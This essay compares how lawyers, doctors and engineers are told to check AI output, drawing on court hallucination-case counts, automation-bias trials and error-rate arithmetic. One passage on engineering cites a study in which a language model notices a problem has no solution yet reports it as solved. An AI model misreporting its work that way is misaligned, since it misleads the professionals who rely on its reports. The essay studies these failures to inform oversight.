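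Under the FSMB policy, a physician who fails to apply human judgement to "any output of AI" violates their professional duties, so the doctor's 540 unread approvals look like 540 violations. The doctor could reply that they used their judgement beforehand, when they chose which drugs and which patients the agent could handle. The policy doesn't specify whether that is enough, though it directs boards to consider accountability as AI systems become more autonomous.

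A licensing board may not get to decide the matter. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has gone ahead with a pilot of AI-enabled prescription renewal even though the state's medical licensing board called for its suspension. In a letter that Public Citizen published, 11 organisations urged the FSMB to push state boards to oppose such systems until their legality and safety have been reviewed. A duty that falls only on doctors would not apply to anyone if a system renewed prescriptions without a doctor.

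These documents also don't specify how much of an agent's log the professional should read. Software can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends. The agent can also write a summary of its work, but that summary is itself AI output and may be wrong. Alabama's bar sensibly tells lawyers to ask vendors what audit trail a product keeps.

### Why the rules differ

Court filings face stricter rules than letters of advice, partly because only filings go to an opponent who has every reason to look for mistakes. An invented case is one of the easiest mistakes to prove, and the resulting embarrassments have led courts and bar associations to focus on citations.

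Engineers' errors can take much longer to show than lawyers' errors. A false case citation may come to light within weeks, whereas an undersized roof can stand for years until a heavy snowfall. The ACEC Research Institute, which interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, insurers, regulators and other groups, stresses that bridges and water systems have to work safely for decades. An engineer can't wait that long to learn whether a check was good enough, so it makes sense for boards to regulate how engineers work and what they keep on file. By the same logic, medicine should have strict rules on checking too, since a doctor may mistake the slow damage from a wrong dose for the disease, but it mostly lacks such rules.

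Signatures probably explain much of that gap. Engineers seal a limited number of documents, each at a definite moment, so a board can demand a lot of work before they seal each one. Lawyers sign court papers, and their strictest duties in New York and California apply to those papers. Doctors sign notes, orders and prescriptions all day. A doctor who spent ten minutes checking each of 60 items would need ten hours.

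Doctors are also less likely than lawyers to have chosen the tool they use. Alabama's bar warns that choosing an AI tool without evaluating its accuracy may itself be incompetent, which is fair to a solo lawyer but would make little sense for a hospital doctor. The FSMB still holds doctors responsible, as Payne reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has also reviewed some medical tools. Under New Mexico's policy, FDA clearance is one way for a tool to qualify for clinical use. No equivalent agency reviews lawyers' research tools.

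Junior lawyers at large firms may have no more say over their software than doctors do. California's guidance tells them not to follow a supervisor's order to use AI if doing so would break their own duties, which is hard for a first-year lawyer to do.

These features leave much unexplained. Engineers in Texas and North Carolina put the same kind of seal on the same kind of building, but only North Carolina's guidelines call for them to be able to reproduce the AI's output. The work can't explain this difference, which comes from the two boards' choices about the same technology.

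### Is AI only a tool?

Bodies that have added few rules tend to argue that existing duties are enough because AI is a tool and professionals have always been responsible for their tools. The Texas engineering board takes this view, and Alabama's bar takes a similar one. An FSMB task force, set up after a 2019 symposium, also concluded that AI should count as a tool for medical practice.

The argument rests on four premises:

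1. Professionals remain responsible for results they produce with a tool.
2. General duties such as competence and care apply however the professional produced the result.
3. A professional can find out, at a reasonable cost, whether the output is good enough.
4. Rules written specifically for AI would go out of date sooner than general ones.

The first two arguments are sound. Filing a memo unread is as careless when an AI wrote it as when a trainee did. The fourth argument is plausible, but it counts mainly against rules about particular products.

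The third premise is the weak one, because a full check sometimes takes as long as doing the work. It depends on the kind of error. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a couple of minutes, even if finding a real one would have taken all afternoon. Finding what the AI left out takes far longer. To be certain that the agent missed no relevant document, somebody has to read all 19,700 that it rejected, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The lawyer can read everything and save no time, give up the agent, or read some of the documents and risk missing something. A fixed fee and a deadline both favour the third option, and the client is unlikely to notice.

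Negligence law does not clearly require the full check either. In 1947 the judge who decided the tugboat radio case suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a full check costs $2,000, and there is a 1% chance of an error that would cost the client $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the full check could be reasonable. A $200 check that catches half of such errors would prevent $500 of expected loss, so skipping it would be hard to defend. Malpractice juries rarely do this calculation, but on these figures a lawyer could meet the standard of care and still fall short of guidance to review every output.

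The rules also differ somewhat on which old duties apply. The Texas board compares AI to other software, but Alabama's bar says it is "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". An engineer can largely rely on a program after testing it, while a lawyer has to keep supervising an assistant. The New York State Bar Association seems to have found neither comparison quite right for agents, because it has a separate guideline for agentic AI in addition to one on supervising "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems".

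The strongest reply is that nobody is entitled to the savings from using AI. If a professional doesn't have the time or money to check an AI's work, the duty of competence already requires them not to use AI for that job. Similarly, a partner who is too busy to review a trainee's brief must not file it, and nobody thinks this calls for a new rule about trainees. Lawyers have also adapted to similar software before. American courts have accepted programs that sort documents for lawsuits since 2012, and lawyers often check them by sampling the documents the program rejected.

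This reply is convincing for an engineer designing one building, who can do the work in the usual way, but less so for the lawyer with 20,000 documents. If the lawyer reads a random 300 of the 19,700 documents the agent rejected and finds nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident that the agent wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them. But the agent could still have missed nearly 197 relevant documents, and it found only 300. The two sides in a lawsuit can at least negotiate the sample size or ask the judge to decide it, while a doctor with an agent that renews prescriptions has no opposing side or judge to help set one.

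Existing duties are therefore enough for the false reference, which anyone can look up. For the agent, they establish who is to blame but not how much checking to do. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) made a related complaint, calling the guidance for lawyers "incomplete, imprecise, or incorrect". Lawyers may not need a new duty, since an ethics committee could set sample sizes and checkpoints in an opinion on the existing ones. But somebody has to set them, and neither the FSMB nor the New Mexico board has done so for the clinic with 540 unread approvals.

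## How AI errors are counted in each profession

Showing that a rule reduces AI errors requires knowing how many errors professionals made and how often they used AI. The lawyers' errors that courts noticed are on public record, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Medicine and engineering seem to have no comparable record.

### The public record in law

Most figures on AI errors in court come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a free online database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions from courts and tribunals around the world in which a party relied on content that AI had made up. The decision must discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, and the court must have found or implied that the party relied on such content. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but Charlotin has included some decisions where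 nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and he calls this a judgment call.

An error gets into Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. The database misses invented cases that a lawyer catches before filing, and those that an opponent points out privately so that the lawyer can correct the brief. It also misses errors in letters of advice and contracts, unless they end up in court. A decision normally gets one row, however many false citations the judge found. For example, the single row for the Avianca case lists ten instances of fabricated case law.

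Some entries in Charlotin's database may not be AI errors. Lawyers cited non-existent cases before chatbots, though rarely. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point to a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Axis Intelligence, which runs a smaller tracker, listed the case as an AI incident anyway, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Charlotin often has little more evidence that AI was used. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded his database in October 2026 and found that 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied".

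The list grew about tenfold in fifteen months.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 3.1 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The July 2025 figure comes from Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a system safety mailing list. The December figure comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The May figure is from the database's own page, and Vaquill took the October figure from the same page. The latest exact count is slightly higher. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found 2,203 cases in the database on 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

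By these figures, the list was still growing fast in 2026 but was no longer speeding up. The figures can't show whether the new rules caused this, because the pace depends partly on how quickly Charlotin can find and read decisions, and he may add a decision months after the court issued it.

In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. Courts probably miss more of these errors than invented cases, because a search will find the cited authority.

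### Lawyers and everyone else

Competence rules bind lawyers, but most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's download, 885 involved people representing themselves. Even if a state bar got all its lawyers to check every citation, the list would still grow. By April 2026 the database also included 16 judges, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders.

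Entries involving lawyers have also risen steeply. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. A warning is enough for an entry, so not all of these are punishments. Hicks (2026) reported in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the worldwide number involving licensed lawyers had passed 800 by mid-November.

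For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn read the court orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up each lawyer's firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, and in 18 of those it was some version of ChatGPT.

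Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a solo lawyer or small firm that represents the plaintiff and uses ChatGPT. This fairly describes who gets caught, but it doesn't show that solo lawyers are more likely to make the mistake each time they use AI. Small practices dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and large firms do a lot of work that never reaches a judge. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before filing, so their lawyers could be just as careless with a chatbot and never appear in the database. To compare the two groups, a researcher would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each made.

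Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, including a family lawyer whom courts called out four times in 30 days. A rule that works on most lawyers may do nothing to stop someone like that.

### The British count

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for Britain. On 28 October he announced that it had reached 100 entries, whereas in February 2025 he had known of only two or three cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law-firm teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. Nearly half of all entries come from the Employment Tribunal (24%) and the First-tier Tribunal (21%), where many people represent themselves.

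Lee uses broader criteria than Charlotin, including suspected and disputed errors, and warns that an entry does not establish that anybody used AI. In a separate search of published judgments, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarised a Guardian story. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a tear-jerking victim statement. That is a serious misuse of AI, but it doesn't show whether barristers check their citations.

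About 18 British entries involve lawyers, which is too few to judge the effect of the *Ayinde* decision. A handful of extra cases could come from chance or from one tribunal publishing more of its decisions.

### Doctors and engineers

Nobody seems to have published a count of incident reports, malpractice claims or board complaints that involve generative AI in medicine. The Canadian analysis of 46 requests for legal advice comes closest, but it counts doctors' questions rather than their mistakes.

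The lack of reports is weak evidence that AI errors in medicine are rare, because existing reporting systems would mostly miss them. American manufacturers must report serious malfunctions of medical devices to the FDA, but an AI scribe that only writes notes is generally not a medical device. An incident report depends on a nurse or doctor noticing the error and realising that AI caused it, and medical charts have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who checks a court filing for mistakes. Malpractice claims can take years, and many end in confidential settlements. If a board disciplined a doctor for signing an AI-written note of a heart examination that never happened, it would probably file the case under inadequate records, and a researcher reading the totals would not see that AI was involved.

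Medicine could measure its error rate more easily than law can. The company that supplies an AI scribe can count every note the software drafts, so the number of uses is knowable even if it isn't public. A hospital could pick 500 notes at random and compare each with the recording of the visit. If 15 contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 5%. The hospital would need patients' permission, and the recordings must not have been deleted. If it also kept a record of what the tool produced and what the human changed, as Sherman suggests, it could count the errors doctors removed before signing.

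CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a confidential system for learning from engineering mistakes, began in Britain in 2005. Engineers report safety concerns about structures, and CROSS removes names and publishes the lessons with expert comments. Confidentiality makes people more willing to admit mistakes. But reporting is voluntary and CROSS has no count of the designs that went well, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its reports. Nobody appears to have used them to produce a figure for generative AI errors.

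Disciplinary records are no better for counting AI errors in engineering. An engineer who seals drawings without controlling the work breaks the same rule whether a chatbot or a contractor produced them, so the board has no particular reason to record which it was. Insurers hear about disputes that never reach a board, but they usually keep claims data private, and a claim over an undersized beam may arrive years after the engineer designed it. No insurer seems to have published a count of AI-related claims against engineers.

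Surveyors may have found a solution by accident. The RICS standard lets firms that use AI for high-volume work check random samples of the output at regular intervals, and each sample gives an error rate per use. If RICS collected the results, it would have better figures than lawyers, doctors or engineers have.

### Why more cases may not mean more carelessness

The number of recorded cases depends on three things multiplied together:

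*recorded cases = uses of AI × errors per use × share of errors that courts record*

Suppose a state's lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in a year. The state then adopts a strict verification rule while AI use keeps spreading.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 200 | 600 |
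| Share of those that courts record | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 60 |

Recorded cases have tripled, even though an AI-assisted filing is now half as likely to contain a fake citation. That implies six times as many AI-assisted filings, or three times as many if judges have also become twice as good at noticing fake citations. A rule can make lawyers more careful and still leave judges with grounds to complain about their workload, because they face 600 bad filings instead of 200.

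AI use in legal filings has grown a lot. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen federal civil complaints from each year. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. False alarms were rare, at one in 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. But a detector will miss lawyers who research with AI and then write the document unaided, and they can still cite a fake case.

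More people are also going to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared federal civil filings before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. In two large categories of case, about 14% of the complaints these plaintiffs wrote without a court form showed signs of AI drafting, after allowing for false alarms. Those complaints contained more citations than the others. The database would therefore probably have grown even if nobody had become less careful.

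Dividing the database's figures by the detector's does not give regulators a reliable rate of errors per use. From 2024 to 2025, American entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold while the flagged share of complaints tripled, which would mean that errors per use rose about fivefold. But the 2024 share comes from just seven flagged complaints, the sample mixes lawyers with people representing themselves, and judges were probably much more alert by 2025. Dividing by all lawsuits is no better. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) raised the possibility that the 719 cases then listed were a tiny fraction of American litigation. They were, but most of that litigation may have involved no AI, so the comparison understates the risk for a lawyer who uses it.

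eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explains the rise, and asked why nobody had turned up a lot of older cases in that event. The reason may be the way Charlotin collects them. If a judge in 2023 failed to notice a fake case, there is no decision for him to find, and few people go back and reread old briefs. Better detection would therefore mostly raise the numbers for recent years. The count could also fall for a bad reason. Once fake citations become routine, judges may strike them out in a footnote, and a passing reference does not qualify for the database.

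Error rates also change as the tools change. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are the rates before any lawyer has checked the draft. A lawyer who checked equally badly throughout would have filed far fewer false citations in 2024 and more again in late 2025, regardless of any guidance from the bar.

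### A study that could settle it

A researcher could separate the effect of a rule from the effect of new models by comparing states that adopted a rule on different dates, since new models reach every state at about the same time. New York's Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026, and California's SB 574 follows on 1 January 2027. Other states have no binding rule.

The researcher would draw random samples of briefs signed by lawyers in each state, from before and after each date, whether or not a judge had complained about them. Checkers who did not know the state or the date would look up every citation and read a smaller sample of the cited cases to see whether they support the argument. Suppose the share of briefs with a fabricated citation fell from 2.0% to 1.2% in New York, and from 2.0% to 1.7% in states without a rule. The rule's estimated effect would be the difference between the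 two falls, 0.5 percentage points. The samples should also include some briefs from before 2022, because human lawyers make citation errors too.

If 1% of briefs contain a fabricated citation and the rule halves that, the study would need roughly 11,000 briefs from each of two states in each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a tool that makes checking that many feasible by comparing their citations with more than 18 million in its collection. People would still have to check any citations the tool can't match, since a real case may be missing from the collection.

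A state might adopt a rule because of a recent run of embarrassing cases, which could have died down anyway. A comparison with New York's federal courts might help show whether this happened there, since many of the same lawyers work in those courts and Part 161 does not apply. National firms might also apply New York's rule in all their offices, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. And if the rule deterred some lawyers from using AI, fabricated citations would fall without anyone checking more carefully. To distinguish lower use from better checking, researchers would need to survey lawyers about their AI use or get usage figures from vendors.

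Nobody seems to have done this study. Shah and Levy could not make a causal comparison of this kind for AI because everyone got access to each model at once, but they plan to look for hallucinated citations in complaints. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal from Oliver Roberts, which would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. The resulting list would be more complete than one researcher can compile, but it would still leave out unnoticed errors and filings without errors.

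A study of doctors would need a different design, because patients' notes are not public. A hospital group could introduce a checking rule in its clinics in random order over a year and audit a sample of notes from each clinic every month. The group would not have to wait for a medical board to act, and the random order would prevent the clinics with the worst records from choosing to adopt the rule first.

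## Do professionals catch AI errors when they check?

Lawyers, doctors and engineers are all supposed to catch AI errors. Nobody has measured whether a rule makes them better at it, but researchers have measured how well people check AI output, usually by giving them output with known errors. Most of these experiments involved doctors. In many of them, people missed many errors, though how many depended heavily on what they were checking and what they checked it against.

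### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions with too little scrutiny. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot. The group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, by 14 percentage points according to the trial's preprint.

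That gap probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit that doctors in the comparison group got from correct advice. A third group with no AI would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did.

A 2026 successor, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings as a remedy. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three unrelated language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, but the size of the benefit is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4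 to 13.9 points).

The traffic light may work less well in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a model trained on much of the same text may make it too.

Another remedy is to check the AI's answer against its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from a tool built on Llama-4 Scout, judged whether each source supported the tool's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

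In 48 of these decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the tool's was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the tool, they kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and this part of the study was not randomised, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support. Still, the result is a warning for any rule that tells professionals to read the source. The tool had picked the sources these physicians read, and they might have found a guideline that contradicted the tool if they had searched for themselves.

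Experiments with medical images differ widely on how often doctors accept wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

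Pathologists in a randomised trial were much better at resisting the AI's errors. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and by the strictest measure the pathologists were led into error in 12. Two studies are too few to establish why the results differ so much. The mammogram categories have no sharp boundaries, which may give radiologists less basis for rejecting a confident suggestion. In both studies the doctors had the original image, whereas a doctor reading an AI summary of a long medical record may not open the record.

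Explanations from the AI tool don't seem to help professionals catch its errors much. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it reviews, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors. These findings weaken the case for the FSMB's idea that doctors should offer an interpretation of how a tool reached its recommendation.

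Doctors also reject good advice. In a trial Goh and colleagues published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. When the dermatology physicians were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer only 64.3% of the time. A rule that simply made doctors more suspicious of AI would therefore cause them to miss some correct diagnoses.

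### When the AI checks the doctor

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician's work rather than the other way round. The tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and responds with a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

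*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Penda had randomly assigned access within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits involved AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

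In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. They began to act on more alerts, and the tool's effect grew. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

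A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did any better. It randomised 103 clinical officers and followed about 9,300 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. But experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were clearly more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group.

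Part of the explanation may be that the reviewers in both studies judged the written record, which AI Consult also reads. Clinicians who respond to its prompts will write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the physicians in the first study also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions. But treatment rarely fails within two weeks in either group, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect from failure rates.

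The red alerts provide the trial's most useful finding for rule-makers. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these visits, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Too much trust in AI was not the main problem here. Penda did not add incentives or enforcement during this trial, and clinicians only had to click to proceed. A medical board that requires doctors to tick a box saying they have reviewed an AI note should expect similarly little thought from them.

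### Legal research tools and law students

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and Stanford colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of legal AI, tested the products, not the lawyers using them. It found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 alone, but fell far short of the "hallucination-free" citations LexisNexis had advertised. These figures describe 2024 products and shouldn't be used as error rates for today's.

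The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. A tool that searches a legal database will usually cite real cases, so a lawyer who only confirms that the cases exist will miss many of its errors.

Schwarcz and colleagues came closer to testing how well people check AI output in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial with upper-level law students. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview model and two with Vincent, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers, according to Michigan Law (2025). Graders preferred the AI-assisted work on four of the six tasks. An early version of the study had 127 students, according to Best of AI. The published version has 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent.

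AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that, in the published results, productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The graders assessed finished work, so these errors remained after whatever checking the students did. This is decent evidence that a tool connected to legal sources can leave a careful user no worse off. The trial did not establish how many false statements the students removed, so it doesn't give a catch rate. Practising lawyers also have more reason to check than the students, who had no client and no licence to lose, but they have other cases competing for their time.

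### Nothing yet on engineers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which engineers review AI calculations or drawings that contain known errors. This is a serious gap because the NCEES statement and the North Carolina guidelines both depend on an engineer finding such errors before sealing the work.

The available research covers the models or other kinds of expert. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model may detect that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. An engineer who reads only the final answer would get no warning. The researchers confirmed each correct answer with two independent solvers, and for some types of problem they also used OpenSees, a conventional structural simulation program. An engineer can check the steel beam in much the same way.

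In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents helped run three scientific experiments under human supervision. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced, partly because other agents often caught them first. The human was most useful for checking plots and noticing results that made no physical sense, while the agents found faults in code and logs. Similarly, an engineer reviewing an agent's design for a six-storey frame would probably spot a column that looks too thin more easily than a wrong load in an input file.

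*EduPanel* (2026) provides a clearer catch rate. Education experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Rating a lesson is more subjective than checking a roof design, so an engineer should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

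### Some models guess far more than others

New York's Part 161 sets the same requirements for lawyers whichever AI tool produced the draft, and the FSMB's policy is nearly as general. But when current models lack the right answer, they differ greatly in how often they give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions in fields including law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or none, among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

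Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, each had a rate of 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Google and OpenAI figures are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis dropped some questions from the test in October that had become too easy. This shouldn't matter much, since the rate depends only on questions that a model failed to get right.

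A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model the best choice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right at its maximum setting, more than any other model. Its net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore more than half. A model that got only 50% right but had a hallucination rate of 4% would give wrong answers to 2% of the questions. A lawyer would get many more right answers from Fable but would have about six times as many false ones to catch.

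These are hard questions that test what a model remembers, and a product that searches a database should do better. Still, a check that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for another. The ABA's "reasonable understanding" of the specific tool could cover this if lawyers took it to include measured error rates. Regulators have good reason not to name approved models, because a single release cut OpenAI's error rate by 41 percentage points. They also can't assume that newer models are safer, since Liu and colleagues found more false citations from GPT-5.1 than from a model released the year before. A rule could instead require firms to find out the error rate of the model they currently use and to check more when that rate is high.

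### One brief with forty citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, the AI fabricates 2% of its citations, and the lawyer's check catches 90% of the fakes. Each citation then has a 0.2% chance of being a fake that gets through (2% × 10%). The chance that none of the 40 does is 0.998 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 92.3%. At least one fake will therefore slip through in about 7.7% of such briefs. The general formula is:

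*risk = 1 − (1 − share fabricated × share missed)^number of citations*

| | Share fabricated | Share the check catches | Chance that at least one slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 0% | 55% |
| Careful lawyer | 2% | 90% | 7.7% |
| Better tool, less attentive lawyer | 0.5% | 60% | 7.7% |
| Automatic lookup | 2% | 99% | 0.8% |

The better tool invents a quarter as many cases, but the lawyer now misses four times as large a share of them, so the risk is the same. Such a fall in attention is plausible, because the share of drafts containing a fake has dropped from more than half to less than one in five, and a lawyer who keeps finding nothing will be tempted to skim. Psychologists have similarly found that people in simulated baggage screening miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

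Boredom doesn't affect an automatic lookup. The software picks out each citation, searches a database for that volume and page, and compares the case name it finds with the one in the brief. In this example, it cuts the risk to about 0.8% even with the worse tool. The 99% figure is an assumption, and a person would still have to look up any genuine cases missing from the database.

Fakes tend to come in batches, as in the English case with 18 of them, so the formula is not quite right to treat each citation as independent. Checking is also uneven. A 90% catch rate could mean that every lawyer finds nine fakes in ten, or that nine lawyers in ten check everything and the tenth checks nothing. In the second case, only about 5.5% of briefs would contain a fake, all from the lawyers who never check. Urging those lawyers to be careful is unlikely to work, but a lookup that the court's filing system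 ran on every brief would catch most of the fakes anyway.

### What a lookup cannot find

A citation lookup catches citations to cases that don't exist, but it passes real cases that the lawyer has misdescribed. In 42% of the cases in Charlotin's database, a party had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Suppose another 2% of the brief's citations misdescribe real cases, and the lawyer catches 60% of them by reading. Even with the automatic lookup, the brief has about a 28% chance of containing at least one bad citation of either kind. Nearly all of that risk comes from misdescribed real cases, because the lookup has almost eliminated the fakes.

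AI reviewers can find some of the errors that a lookup misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Each additional reviewer will also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not count. An AI checker described in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60% of the mistakes that researchers had inserted into papers on AI. When people examined the 316 problems it reported in other papers, 83% were genuine. A lawyer or engineer could check a list like that quickly enough to make it worthwhile.

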